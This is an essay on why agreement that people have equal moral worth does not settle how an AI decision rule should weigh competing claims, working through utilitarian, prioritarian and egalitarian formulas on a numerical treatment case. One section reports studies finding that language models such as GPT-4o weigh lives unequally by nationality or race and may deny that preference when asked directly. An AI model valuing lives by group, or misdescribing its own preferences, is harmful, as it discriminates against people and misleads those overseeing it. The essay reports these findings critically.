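# Why agreement on equal moral worth does not settle how an AI should weigh competing interests

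## Equal moral worth and the choices a decision rule must make

Equal moral worth, also called basic equality or moral equality, is the premise that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's. Nearly all contemporary moral and political theorists accept some version of it, but they disagree about what it requires when several people need help and there is not enough for all of them. Hospitals, courts and governments have always faced such cases. Designers of AI systems now face them too, because a system that ranks patients for treatment or learns from users' conflicting preferences needs a rule for weighing one person's interests against another's.

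The premise of equal moral worth rules out views that people have actually held. Through much of history, people in power assumed that some human beings were naturally inferior and so discounted their interests, much as they discounted those of animals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) traces how writers such as Mary Wollstonecraft, Frederick Douglass and the Haitian-born scientist Anténor Firmin had to argue against that belief before later theorists could take equal worth as a starting point. The entry it replaced, *Egalitarianism* (2002), describes a person who rejects the premise as someone who thinks that members of a higher caste or a favoured race, or people who have admired traits to an unusual degree, should count for more in deciding what morality requires.

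### Equal worth, equal shares and equal authority

Equal worth is distinct from equal shares, though people easily infer one from the other. In *Two Concepts of Basic Equality*, Nikolas Kirby (2017) distinguishes equal worth, which people already have and others should recognise, from equality of resources, opportunity or happiness, which a society can achieve or fail to achieve. A parent who cares equally about two children may spend most of the family's money on the one who is ill without ranking the other lower. In *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, Richard Arneson (2014) writes that basic equality by itself "implies nothing about the value of everyone having the same", though he leaves open that it might serve as one premise in a longer argument for equal shares.

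Kirby also distinguishes equal worth from its basis, the fact about human beings that gives them this worth. Candidates include the capacity to reason, common needs and vulnerabilities, and creation in God's image, but none has won general agreement. Arneson favours rational agency but acknowledges a problem. If having more of this capacity makes him matter more than his cat, it is unclear why Einstein does not matter more than him. Arneson has no adequate answer, but he still accepts equal worth because he finds the claim overwhelmingly plausible. For most purposes, a designer can also accept equal worth without settling its basis. The basis matters in practice when someone has to decide whether a fetus, a person with severe dementia or an animal is among those who count.

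Equal worth comes in two versions, which Kirby calls equal value and equal weight. According to equal value, all human beings are precious in themselves, as a great painting or a sacred rite might be, and to the same degree. According to equal weight, promoting any one person's good (her happiness, welfare or interests) counts for as much as promoting anyone else's. Christians who believed that God values every soul alike could live with a society of peasants and kings, since a soul's value did not depend on how well its owner's earthly life went. Such a society is harder to accept under equal weight. A decision rule needs equal weight because it has to compare people's claims, meaning their interests in getting help from a decision or in escaping harm from it.

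The best-known slogan for equal weight is "everybody to count for one, nobody for more than one". John Stuart Mill attributed it to Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism. Mill's report is nearly the only evidence for the attribution, and Kirby notes that a source for the words in Bentham is surprisingly hard to find. Bentham did write that the happiness of the most helpless pauper makes up as large a part of the general happiness as that of the richest member of the community.

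The slogan that everyone counts for one has at least two readings. It may mean that an extra unit of happiness has the same moral value whoever gets it, in which case anyone who gives extra weight to the worse off breaks the rule. Kirby suggests a looser reading, on which a given total of good in one person's life is worth as much as the same total in anyone else's. This allows a unit to matter more when a person has few of them. He thinks the looser reading was arguably Mill's own view, and cites Mill's remark that equal amounts of happiness are equally desirable whoever feels them, but that remark seems to fit the stricter reading at least as well. Still, Kirby's argument does not depend on Mill. It needs only the sound point that one can count people equally without counting every unit equally.

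Kirby's larger claim is that many philosophers who call all people equals mean Equal Authority, the idea that nobody is by nature under anyone else's command, rather than Equal Worth. He contends that Hobbes, Locke and Kant argued from Equal Authority without basing it on the equal importance of each person's good. The two ideas are compatible, but Equal Worth concerns how a decision treats people's interests, while Equal Authority concerns who had the right to make it. A company could build a system that gave every patient's interests exactly the weight they were due and still wrong those patients by violating their Equal Authority, if nobody had authorised the company to choose the rule.

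Kirby is arguing against an influential picture from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Brown (2009), in *The Egalitarian Plateau*, explains that Dworkin saw a great many political theories as competing interpretations of one abstract principle, every citizen's right to equal concern and respect from the government. This common ground is the "egalitarian plateau". Narveson (1983), in *Reply to Dworkin*, quotes Dworkin's barest statement of it: "the interests of the members of the community matter, and matter equally". Narveson doubted that people could first accept such an abstract principle and then look for its best version, because those on opposite sides of a dispute, such as one over subsidised medicine, might both appeal to it. According to a review of Dworkin's work in The New York Review of Books, people agree that no government may argue that black citizens matter less than white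 ones, but they do not agree on what else equal concern entails.

### Four views that start from the premise

Utilitarians hold that the right choice is the one that produces the greatest total wellbeing. They count everyone's wellbeing equally, and they hold that the distribution of the total does not matter in itself. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a utilitarian prefers a society where Anna has 1 unit of wellbeing and Bob has 100 to one where each has 20, because the total is 101 rather than 40.

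Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. The size of the benefit also counts, but the extra weight depends on how badly off the recipient is in absolute terms, not on how they compare with other people.

Egalitarians, in the narrow sense, believe that it is in itself bad for some people to be worse off than others. Most of them also want people's lives to go well, so they weigh equality against total wellbeing. Parfit (1995) observes in *Equality or Priority?* that most of us are egalitarians in a much wider sense, because most of us believe in some kind of equality.

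Contractualists, who follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, hold that a principle is right if no one could reasonably reject it. They test a principle by comparing individuals' objections to it and to its alternatives, one person at a time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, the view rests on the equal moral status of people as rational agents.

Philosophers disagree about whether utilitarians belong on the plateau. Arneson points out that one can add up wellbeing without regard to the boundaries between persons, and he concludes that utilitarianism involves no commitment to their equal status. Mill would have answered that equal worth amounts to counting each person's happiness equally. Arneson's objection has force if equal status is a belief about persons, but utilitarians still give each person's happiness equal weight, which is enough to include them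 in the disagreement.

### What a rule has to settle

Whoever writes a rule for weighing competing claims must decide whose interests count. Some philosophers include only human beings. Others include all persons, which might exclude a fetus and include an intelligent alien. Still others include every creature that can feel. Arneson would count a cat's pleasure but give it less than full weight.

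The writer of the rule must also decide what to measure. Money is easy to count, but two people with the same income are not equally well off if one must spend half of it on medicine. Preference satisfaction is also difficult to use, because people used to little may be content with little, while someone raised in luxury may need oysters and fine wine to be equally content. John Rawls proposed a list of all-purpose means, including rights, opportunities and income. Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum look instead at what people are actually able to do and be. The result also depends on the period measured. Arneson imagines Sam, a very old man who has had a great life but is now in a very bad condition. Sam is among the worst off if we consider only his present state, but among the best off if we consider his whole life.

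A decision rule may also have to weigh the size of a benefit against how badly off its recipient is. Thomas Nagel imagined a father choosing between a city, where his disabled child could get special treatment, and a suburb, where his healthy child would flourish. In Parfit's numerical version, the healthy child's well-being would be 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the disabled child's would be 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb. The healthy child would gain five units from the suburb, and the disabled child one from the city. Nagel thought it more urgent to help the disabled child even though the benefit would be smaller, but he allowed that other considerations might outweigh that urgency.

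A decision rule must also specify whether many small benefits can together outweigh one large one. Suppose a hospital can spare either a thousand people a mild illness or one person a grave one. A utilitarian adds up the thousand smaller benefits and may find that their total is greater. A contractualist compares the strongest individual objection on each side and, with some exceptions, does not add up different people's objections.

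When a good cannot be divided, one fair procedure is a lottery that gives everyone an equal chance of it. Someone who wants the best expected result will instead give the good to whoever will probably gain most.

A human official can often leave these choices vague. Brookings' *The tensions between explainable AI and good public policy* contrasts machine-learning algorithms, which need a precisely specified objective, with politics, where it is often possible and even desirable to avoid spelling out conflicting aims. In its example, the makers of a school grading policy wanted to prevent grade inflation but had not announced that aim beforehand. Holding grades down school by school conflicted with fairness to individual pupils, and the injustice fell on those who had worked hardest to overcome unfavourable circumstances. Coyle and Weller (2020), in *“Explaining” machine learning reveals policy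 challenges*, argue more generally that the need for explicit objectives may expose trade-offs that policymakers had left implicit.

How visible the trade-offs are depends on the kind of software. Anyone who reads a scoring formula can see its weights. A model that learns from past decisions also gives some interests more weight than others, but nobody wrote those weights down, and the designers may not know them. They still chose whose decisions the model learns from. Both kinds of software return an answer in every case, which forces a choice between interests, and the builders decide whether anyone else can see what they chose.

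Even a designer who wants to be explicit faces choices nested within other choices. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) turns what it calls patterns of justice into mathematical conditions that a decision rule either meets or fails. The egalitarian condition requires equal expected utility across the relevant groups. Under maximin, the designer picks the rule whose worst-off group has the highest expected utility, and under sufficientarianism everyone should reach a minimum expected utility. These conditions differ, but they all use expected utility, so a designer who chooses among them has already decided what to measure and how to treat probabilities.

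*Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026) describes an experiment that varied an AI agent's ethical stance while keeping the underlying model the same. The agent consulted philosophical texts as it worked on dividing scarce resources among patients. One stance combined the idea that every patient's claim carries equal moral weight with an instruction to minimise inequality in how far patients' needs are met. A utilitarian could accept equal weight but reject the instruction, since it adds a commitment about distribution.

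### The running case

One person is at wellbeing level 20 and another is at 70. An indivisible unit of help, such as one course of treatment, can go to only one of them, and the other's level will not change. Helping the worse-off person raises her level by 10 units, so the two end up at 30 and 70. Helping the better-off person raises his level by 20 units, so they end up at 20 and 90.

The example follows Parfit's treatment of such cases in making some stipulations to keep other issues out. Each unit is an equal benefit at any level, so a rise from 20 to 30 improves a life as much as a rise from 70 to 80. The units therefore cannot stand for money, since the same sum usually does more for someone who is worse off. Neither person deserves the help more or has a prior entitlement to it, and the results of helping either one are certain. Parfit warned that figures like these suggest a precision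 that he believed does not exist even in principle. They are used here only to show who is worse off and who would gain more.

Because the measure is settled and there is one person on each side, the case isolates the conflict between the size of a benefit and the position of its recipient. It mostly sets aside the question of chances, though someone could still propose tossing a coin.

Equal worth does not settle whom to help here because it underdetermines the decision rule, meaning that several conflicting rules are consistent with it. Two rules conflict if they require different choices in at least one possible case. A rule is consistent with equal worth if people can follow it without treating anyone's good as less important because of whose good it is. For instance, the verdict on the running case would stay the same if the two people traded places. A rule that favoured a higher caste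 would fail this test. The thesis is that at least two conflicting rules pass it. Some of the rules that pass may be better than others, and there may be a right answer about whom to help, but an argument for any one of them needs some premise besides equal worth.

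## What equal worth rules out and which rules survive

We can turn equal worth into a test by writing each outcome as a list of wellbeing levels, one per person. In the running case, with the worse-off person's level first, the two stay at (20, 70) without treatment. Treating her leads to (30, 70), and treating him leads to (20, 90).

### Anonymity and the Pareto principle

Anonymity requires that exchanging levels among the people on the list makes an outcome neither better nor worse, so (30, 70) and (70, 30) must rank equally. Both contain one life at 30 and one at 70, and anyone who preferred one outcome would have to think it mattered who got the better life. With more people, the requirement covers every reshuffling. *Invariant Price of Anarchy and Multiplicative Smoothness* (Shilov, Nax and Bolognani, 2026) treats anonymity as optional, since the designer of a shared system may want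 to give some users priority from the start. Someone who accepts equal worth has less freedom to drop anonymity.

Under the Pareto principle, an outcome is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody, so helping either person is better than helping neither. Shilov and his co-authors use a weaker version that applies only when everyone gains, which would not establish that helping one person is better than helping neither. The Pareto principle and anonymity match the two halves of Dworkin's formula, that people's interests matter and that they matter equally. A rule that ranked all outcomes as equally good would satisfy anonymity by giving nobody's wellbeing any weight, but the Pareto principle excludes it.

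Together, anonymity and the Pareto principle settle some cases that neither settles alone. She does better in (65, 25) and he does better in (30, 70), so the Pareto principle doesn't rank these outcomes. But anonymity lets us replace (30, 70) with (70, 30), which is better than (65, 25) for both of them. In general, we sort each list from lowest to highest and compare the entries in order. An outcome is better if its sorted list is at least as high in every position and higher in at least one. In the running case, the lower entry is larger if she gets the treatment (30 against 20), but the higher entry is larger if he does (90 against 70), so this test doesn't rank the two outcomes.

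### Why infinitely many rules pass

Any formula that computes an outcome's score from the sorted list alone satisfies anonymity, because reshuffling people leaves the sorted list unchanged. For example, (30, 70) and (70, 30) are the same list after sorting, so the formula must give them the same score. If the score also goes up whenever some entry in the sorted list rises and none falls, the formula satisfies the Pareto principle as well, because raising one person's level without lowering anyone else's raises at least one sorted entry and lowers none.

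A simple family of formulas shows how many rules this allows. Each formula multiplies the lower level by some positive number w and adds the higher level. Helping her scores 30w + 70 and helping him scores 20w + 90, so she should get the treatment if w is more than 2, and he should get it if w is less than 2. When w is 1, the formula gives the utilitarian total, and he gets the treatment by 110 to 100. When w is 3, she gets it by 160 to 150. Any two values of w, however close, give opposite answers in some cases. For example, a gain of 15.5 for the better-off person outweighs a gain of 10 for the worse-off person when w is 1.5, but not when w is 1.6. Each positive number therefore gives a different rule, so there are infinitely many.

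The family includes values below 1, which make a benefit matter *less* when it goes to the worse-off person. Hardly anyone would defend such a rule, but it treats her and him alike, since either of them would lose out by being the worse-off one. Ruling it out requires a further premise about distribution. Economists usually consider only rules with zero or positive aversion to inequality, and Shilov and colleagues describe a family of such rules in which zero gives the utilitarian sum. Some theorists, including John Harsanyi, have argued that other plausible premises leave only one rule.

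All of this assumes that a level of 30 is the same quality of life for her as for him. Without a common scale, we could triple her numbers and leave his alone. Her gain would then be 30 units instead of 10, and the utilitarian verdict would switch from him to her, although nothing about their lives had changed.

### Rules that fail

A dictatorial rule ranks outcomes by one named person's level. If she is the dictator, (30, 70) scores 30 and (70, 30) scores 70, so the rule violates anonymity. Maximin also uses only one level, that of whoever is worst off. Both outcomes score 30, so maximin satisfies anonymity. But it violates the Pareto principle, because it scores both (20, 90) and (20, 70) at 20, although the first is better for him and worse for nobody. Leximin, a refinement of maximin, breaks such ties by comparing the next-lowest levels, and it satisfies both conditions.

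Caste weights fail for a similar reason. If the first person's caste entitles her to double weight, (30, 70) scores 130 and (70, 30) scores 170. The arithmetic is the same if the double weight goes to citizens of one country or to the rich. Wealth can still count as evidence of wellbeing. A rule that sends money to poor people because the money improves their lives more can pass, since it gives no one extra weight for being poor.

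Anonymity rules out giving double weight to everyone in a higher caste, because the lists it compares record only wellbeing. A defender of caste might argue that his rule is impartial, since if two people exchanged castes along with everything else, it would favour whoever was now in the higher caste. Anonymity rejects the rule anyway, but it also excludes reasons that don't treat anyone as a lesser being. For example, a rule would fail if it favoured the person who deserved the treatment more, or to whom a doctor had promised it. The running case stipulates that no such differences exist, but in real cases somebody has to check for them before using anonymity as a test of equal worth.

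### The objection that equality is an empty idea

The defender of caste has in effect accepted the principle that we should treat like cases alike, which goes back to Aristotle. The legal scholar Peter Westen argued in 1982 that this principle is empty, and that equality is therefore an empty idea. Before we can treat like cases alike, we need to know which likenesses are relevant. We need another principle to determine this, and once we have it, we can simply follow it. O'Brian (2010) sets out this argument in *Equality in Law and Philosophy* and largely agrees with it.

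O'Brian borrows an example from Christopher Peters, who developed Westen's argument. Suppose the law gives parents a tax credit for each dependent child under 18. The tax office mistakenly gives the credit to one parent of a 19-year-old and correctly refuses it to another. The mistake was to depart from the rule, and comparing the two parents only helps us notice it. Peters allows that equality could have some content here if it meant that the second parent should now get the credit because the first one did, but he argues that this would be a bad reason to repeat an error.

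In *Palmer v. Thompson* (1971), the US Supreme Court upheld a city's decision to close its public swimming pools rather than integrate them. The closure deprived black and white residents alike, so a judge who looks only for unequal treatment may find nothing wrong. Westen and Peters think the problem was that the city acted out of racial prejudice.

Westen is right that treating like cases alike settles very little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality* points out that aristocrats and meritocrats can accept it, as long as they may say which differences count. But equal worth has content. It excludes any rule that discounts a person's wellbeing because of caste, so they cannot all accept it.

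Westen could reply that the argument really depends on a substantive claim, that caste has no bearing on how much someone's wellbeing matters, and that we could state this claim without the word "equal". Perhaps we could, but the premise would be the same in different words, and the objection would be about vocabulary.

O'Brian also argues that basic moral principles tell us how to treat each person without regard to how others fare. That seems plausible for the tax credit, because the office can give it to every parent who qualifies. It is much less plausible when two people need the only course of treatment. Whether one person should get it depends partly on the strength of the other's claim, so a rule for such cases has to be comparative.

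The objection does succeed against anyone who hopes to derive a complete rule from equality alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy starts from a more sympathetic view of equality but agrees that no conception of just equality can be deduced from moral equality. It treats the rival conceptions as interpretations of moral equality.

### Nagel's three interpretations

Thomas Nagel's *The Justification of Equality*, his 1977 Tanner Lecture at Stanford, examines utilitarianism, individual rights and egalitarianism as three interpretations of equal moral worth. Nagel thinks their supporters are better understood as disagreeing about *how* to treat people equally, rather than whether to, since all of them try to give equal weight to each person's point of view. To turn that aim into a theory, they have to say what in each person gets the weight and how to combine the weights of different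 people.

Utilitarians count more or less all of a person's interests and add them up. Nagel compares this to majority rule, with votes weighted by how much each person has at stake. Someone can lose on every issue and still have been counted fully. Even utilitarians must decide what to measure. Nagel quotes T. M. Scanlon's example of a man who would give up a decent diet to build a monument to his god. However strongly the man wants the monument, his claim on others for help building it is weaker than his claim would be for help getting enough to eat. In the running case, where the measure is already fixed, the utilitarian helps the better-off person.

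Defenders of rights give weight to a much narrower claim, each person's freedom from certain kinds of direct interference, and they do not add these claims together. Each person has a limited veto over what others may do to him, and it holds even when violating one person's rights would prevent several similar violations. In Nagel's strict usage, there can be no right to medical care and no literal right to life, because sometimes a person will die whatever anyone does. If everyone had a veto over dying, no choice would be permissible in such cases. So neither person in the running case has a right to the treatment, and a morality made up only of rights permits giving it to either.

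Anonymity over outcomes does not apply to a pure rights theory, which assesses actions and does not rank outcomes. The equivalent requirement for such a theory is that everyone has the same rights. This kind of theory arguably fits Kirby's Equal Authority better than it fits equal worth, since it gives no weight to anyone's good beyond what their rights protect.

Nagel's egalitarians take nearly as much into account as utilitarians do, but they rank people's needs by urgency and meet the most urgent first, regardless of how many people have less urgent needs. For each option, they look for the person to whom it is most unacceptable, and they choose the option for which that worst objection is weakest. This view resembles prioritarianism combined with the contractualist method of comparing one person's claim with another's, and it has little to do with disliking gaps between people. In its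 simplest form, it favours the worse-off person in the running case. Nagel finds that form implausible because a large improvement for someone better off can be more urgent than a very small one for someone worse off. Whether her 10 units are more urgent than his 20 depends on how we measure urgency.

Nagel declines to choose among the three and expects a plausible morality to show the influence of them all, but he does try to explain the appeal of the egalitarian reading. He suggests that moral reasoning begins with imagining yourself in other people's positions. You do this for one person at a time, which leaves you with a separate concern for each, and he thinks the natural way to handle separate concerns is to compare them in pairs. But a utilitarian can also imagine each person's position in turn and then add up what she finds, so the step from separate concerns to pairwise comparison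 needs its own defence.

Nagel also admits that he knows of no foundation for an egalitarian view that takes numbers into account, yet he cannot believe that numbers are irrelevant when the choice is between severe hardship for a few people and somewhat milder hardship for many more. In a paper Nagel cites, John Taurek had just argued that one need not save five people rather than one. Nagel does not think Rawls had settled the matter by asking which principles people would choose if they did not know who they would be. The way Rawls sets up the choice guarantees that urgency counts and numbers do not, which was the point in dispute.

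### Whether language models pass

Nobody specifies how much weight a language model should give to different people's lives, but researchers can try to infer the weights from its choices. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed models pairs of outcomes and made them answer "A" or "B". They asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each outcome. They then used these choices to fit a utility to each outcome, represented as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The predicted probability of choosing x over y is Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The predicted choices split evenly when the two means are equal and are nearly unanimous when the means are far apart.

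To compare lives, the researchers varied the number N of people from each country and fitted a curve, U(N) = a ln N + b. The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives from one that has the same fitted utility as a single life from the other. A model that satisfied anonymity would have the same curve for every country and a rate of one to one, if only nationality differed. For GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, the rate was roughly ten American lives to one Japanese life. The model also ranked Chinese lives above American ones and Pakistani lives above Chinese ones. Mazeika and colleagues report that the same model may deny any such preference if asked directly.

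These ratios can be enormous even when the preference behind them is modest, if the model's answers depend only weakly on the number of lives. When two countries' curves have the same slope a, the exchange rate is e^(g/a), where g is the gap between their b values. A gap of 1 gives a rate of about 2.7 when a is 1, but about 12 when a is 0.4. A model may also take nationality as a sign of how badly off people are and give priority to the worse off. That might explain some of GPT-4o's ranking, but hardly a tenfold gap between Japan and the United States.

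*Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) tested the effect of forcing the model to choose. It asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using the 11 countries from the original comparison. When the scale had a midpoint labelled "No preference", the model chose it every time. Without the midpoint, a hierarchy of countries reappeared. The paper concluded that the format of the question had helped create the apparent bias.

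This shows that GPT-4o endorsed equality when it could, but it does not fully answer the original finding. The researchers compared one life with one life, so they did not learn what the model would do with one life against five. A forced choice also need not produce a hierarchy, because a model with no leaning could answer at random, or always say "A", and the results would even out once the order was reversed. A system that has to send one ambulance to one of two people cannot answer "no preference" either, and it fails the test if it breaks ties by nationality.

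Later models differ a good deal. In October 2025 the pseudonymous blogger arctotherium reran the exchange-rate experiment on newer systems in *LLM Exchange Rates Updated*. When the questions were about deaths, GPT-5 valued lives almost exactly equally across countries. Gemini 2.5 Flash valued the most favoured nationality only 33% above the least favoured. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came closest to GPT-4o's pattern. The results were much more unequal for race than for nationality. When the questions were about curing terminal illness, GPT-5 valued white lives about a twentieth as much as others, and most of the other models also valued them far less. Only Grok 4 Fast was roughly even across both race and sex.

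These informal results come from a politically charged blog post and depend heavily on how the questions were worded. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers implied that white lives were worth about half as much as others when the questions concerned years of healthy life, but more than Middle Eastern lives when they concerned deaths. The blogger could not afford to let the models reason first, and their immediate one-letter answers may differ from those they would give after reasoning. GPT-5's answers valued lives in different countries almost equally, but every rule that survives the test would produce that result, so it does not show whom GPT-5 would help in the running case.

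In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) let five models reason before choosing, and varied the task in which they chose, such as writing a news article, a school essay or a Reddit post. Each model's broad priorities hardly changed across tasks, but for the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest. That figure covers outcomes of every kind, including money and animals. The rate between money and human lives varied by a factor of about 1.9.

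Rankings within the category of human life, which covered seven world regions, were among the least stable, so a developer who finds equal treatment in one setting cannot assume it in another. The instability alone does not show that the models valued people unequally, because nearly tied outcomes swap places easily.

Other methods give different results. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often models' decisions in moral dilemmas were biased for or against racial and religious groups. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a net bias of 15.8 percentage points against Hispanic people but only 3.1 points against white people, whereas the blogger had found that it valued white lives far below all others. Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small Google model, showed no bias for or against any group. It seems premature to say that any of these models has a fixed set of weights for different groups. But several of them fail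 the test under at least some conditions, and a developer can check for this by swapping the nationalities or races in a question and seeing whether the answer changes.

That check works only if the question already describes people's wellbeing. *A Global View of How LLMs Value Human Time* (October 2026) found that models set different compensation for a one-hour delay in different countries. This may not violate anonymity, because wages and living costs also differ. Unequal sums might make up for equal losses, while equal sums might overcompensate some people and undercompensate others. The researchers took no position on whether equal or unequal sums would be fair.

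## Weighing the size of a benefit against how badly off the recipient is

Equal worth does not settle how much extra weight, if any, a rule should give to the wellbeing of the worse-off person. Utilitarians, prioritarians and egalitarians disagree about this. We can write each view as a social welfare function, a formula that ranks outcomes by the wellbeing levels of everyone affected. The prioritarian and egalitarian formulas each contain a number that somebody has to choose.

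### Three formulas

From here on, w stands for a person's wellbeing level. Utilitarians add up the levels:

w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ

In the running case, the total favours the better-off person, by 110 to 100.

Prioritarians transform each level before adding:

g(w₁) + g(w₂) + … + g(wₙ)

The function g always rises with w, but it rises more and more slowly, so a unit of wellbeing adds less to the sum the better off its recipient already is. Mathematicians call such a function concave. Many functions have this shape, and a common choice is the one named after the economist Anthony Atkinson:

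g(w) = w^(1−e) / (1−e), or ln w when e = 1

The number e measures inequality aversion. According to Otsuka and Voorhoeve's *Equality versus Priority*, Atkinson and Serge-Christophe Kolm independently arrived at formulas of this kind around 1970. Both applied the formulas to income and considered them egalitarian. Amartya Sen later argued for applying the weights to people's wellbeing instead.

A small benefit to someone at level w gets a weight of w^(−e). A unit of benefit to someone at 20 therefore counts 3.5^e times as much as a unit to someone at 70. When e is 0, the two units count the same and the formula is utilitarian. The ratio is about 1.9 when e is 0.5, 3.5 when e is 1, and about 12 when e is 2.

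In the running case, we compare what her rise from 20 to 30 adds to the sum with what his rise from 70 to 90 adds. When e is 0.5, her rise adds 2.01 and his adds 2.24, so he gets the treatment. When e is 1, her rise adds 0.41 and his adds 0.25, so she gets it. She gets the treatment whenever e is above about 0.59.

As e grows, the worst-off person's level has more influence on the result, and the rule approaches maximin, which favours her by 30 to 20. In *Prioritarianism*, Agmon and Hitchens (2019) describe utilitarianism and maximin as the two limiting cases of prioritarianism. They place most prioritarians between the two, since most believe a large enough gain for the better off can outweigh a loss for the worse off.

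The Atkinson formula is not always consistent with that belief. When e is 2, g(w) is −1/w, which stays below zero however large w becomes. Her rise from 20 to 30 adds 1/60, while raising him from 70 to any higher level adds less than 1/70. So no benefit to him, however large, could outweigh her ten units. Only values of e up to 1 guarantee that a large enough benefit to the better off will always win. Anyone who wants stronger priority than that, without making it absolute in some cases, needs a different curve.

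The formula's result also depends on where zero is set. If we added 100 to every level in the running case, the benefits would stay the same size, but with e at 1 the treatment would now go to him. Otsuka and Voorhoeve set zero at a life that is no better or worse for the person living it than never existing, and 100 at an uncommonly good life. A hospital score from 0 to 100 may set zero elsewhere. The formula generally doesn't work for lives below zero, because negative numbers have no real logarithms or square roots.

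A simple egalitarian formula for two people is

mean − L × gap

where L sets how much the gap matters. Helping her gives a mean of 50 and a gap of 40, so it scores 50 − 40L. Helping him gives a mean of 55 and a gap of 70, so it scores 55 − 70L. The two scores are equal when L is 1/6. If L is 0.1, he gets the treatment by 48 to 46, and if L is 0.2, she gets it by 42 to 41. An L of 1/6 amounts to weighting the lower level twice as heavily as the higher one, which is also where the verdict switched when we simply multiplied the lower level. At 1/2 the formula is maximin. Above 1/2 a benefit to the better-off person makes the outcome *worse*, in violation of the Pareto principle.

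If the two people traded places, none of these scores would change. A prioritarian who sets e at 0.5 and one who sets it at 0.7 both regard the two people as equals, but they give the treatment to different people. The same is true of egalitarians who set L at 0.1 and 0.2. Agreeing that people have equal worth therefore does not settle which value of e or L is better.

Philosophers' examples require quite different values of e and L. Otsuka and Voorhoeve use a gentler version of Nagel's two-children case, in which healthy Ann and disabled Ben end up at 60 and 39 in the city or at 70 and 30 in the suburb, so the suburb's total is only one unit higher. The table gives the values of e and L above which the formulas favour the worse-off person.

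| Case | If the worse-off person gets the benefit | If the better-off person gets it | e above about | L above about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben (Otsuka and Voorhoeve) | 39 and 60 | 30 and 70 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| The running case | 30 and 70 | 20 and 90 | 0.59 | 0.17 |
| Nagel's children (Parfit's figures) | 10 and 20 | 9 and 25 | 1.9 | 0.33 |

A parent who sets e at 1 would take Ben to the city but move Nagel's children to the suburb. Nagel could accept this, since he never treated urgency as decisive. But agreeing that the worse off have some priority does not settle how much. Parfit admits that neither a priority view nor a mixture of equality and utility provides a principled way to set the weights, and that we have to use our judgement.

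### What separates priority from equality

Prioritarians and egalitarians may both help the worse-off person, but for different reasons. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, suggests testing which view somebody holds by asking whether it would be just as urgent to help Nagel's disabled child if he had no healthy sibling. Parfit suspects that Nagel would say yes, in which case Nagel was a prioritarian who used the language of equality. Parfit compares the worse off to people at high altitude, who struggle to breathe because of how high they are and would struggle just as much if nobody were lower down.

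We can test the formulas in a similar way by adding a third person, at level 100, whom the treatment cannot affect. In the prioritarian sum, his term is the same whoever gets the treatment, so it cancels out and the verdict doesn't change. Philosophers call this property separability. The egalitarian formula has to be extended to three people, and one natural way is to average the gaps between each pair. With L at 0.2, helping the worse-off person scored higher when there were only two people. With the third person present, helping her scores 57.3 and helping the better-off person scores 59.3. The verdict switches because raising the better-off person to 90 nearly closes the gap between him and the third person.

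It may seem strange that she could lose the treatment because of a bystander. Egalitarians reply that fairness concerns how people fare compared with one another, so there is no reason to expect facts about other people to be irrelevant. Otsuka and Voorhoeve report that the philosopher John Broome wanted egalitarians to reject separability for this reason. Separability also has a practical advantage for anyone who has to apply a rule. A hospital could compare two patients without knowing how well off everyone else is, whereas an egalitarian hospital would have to decide whether to include the levels of everyone in the ward, the country or the world.

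The best-known objection to egalitarianism concerns what Parfit calls levelling down. Suppose that nobody gets the treatment and some misfortune lowers the better-off person from 70 to 20, the same level as the other person. He is much worse off and she has gained nothing, but they are now equal. Anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself must count this as an improvement in one way. Parfit's harsher example is destroying the eyes of the sighted without benefiting the blind. A prioritarian doesn't consider either change an improvement in any way, because its only effect is that somebody has lost wellbeing.

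Egalitarians can oppose levelling down overall. Parfit distinguishes Moderate Egalitarians, who believe that the loss of wellbeing always outweighs the gain in equality when nobody benefits, from Strong Egalitarians, who believe that it sometimes does not. In our two-person formula, the line between them falls at L = 1/2. With any smaller L, two people at 20 are worse overall than one at 20 and one at 70. The objection to Moderates must therefore be that levelling down is not good in *any* way. Larry Temkin, an egalitarian whom Parfit quotes, thinks it is good in one way. He believes that a world where only some people are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but he would not blind anybody, since equality is not all that matters. Otsuka and Voorhoeve agree with Temkin that the unfairness disappears when everyone is equally badly off.

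Fifteen years later, Parfit (2012), in *Another Defence of the Priority View*, still thought that the objection had considerable force but did not settle the matter. That seems right. People who are not drawn to Temkin's answer will find the priority view more attractive, but those who share his sense of unfairness have not contradicted themselves.

Some egalitarians avoid the objection. They hold that we sometimes ought to treat people equally, for instance because they have contributed equally to some product, without believing that unequal outcomes are bad in themselves. Parfit calls them Deontic Egalitarians and asks us to imagine that half of humanity is at 100 and half at 200, separated by an ocean no one has crossed. If everyone could be at 145 instead, many of us would think that better, even though the average would fall from 150. A Deontic Egalitarian cannot appeal to equality to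 explain this judgment, since nobody has done anyone an injustice. A prioritarian can explain it, because the worse-off half's gains count for more, enough to outweigh the other half's larger losses if e is above about 0.6.

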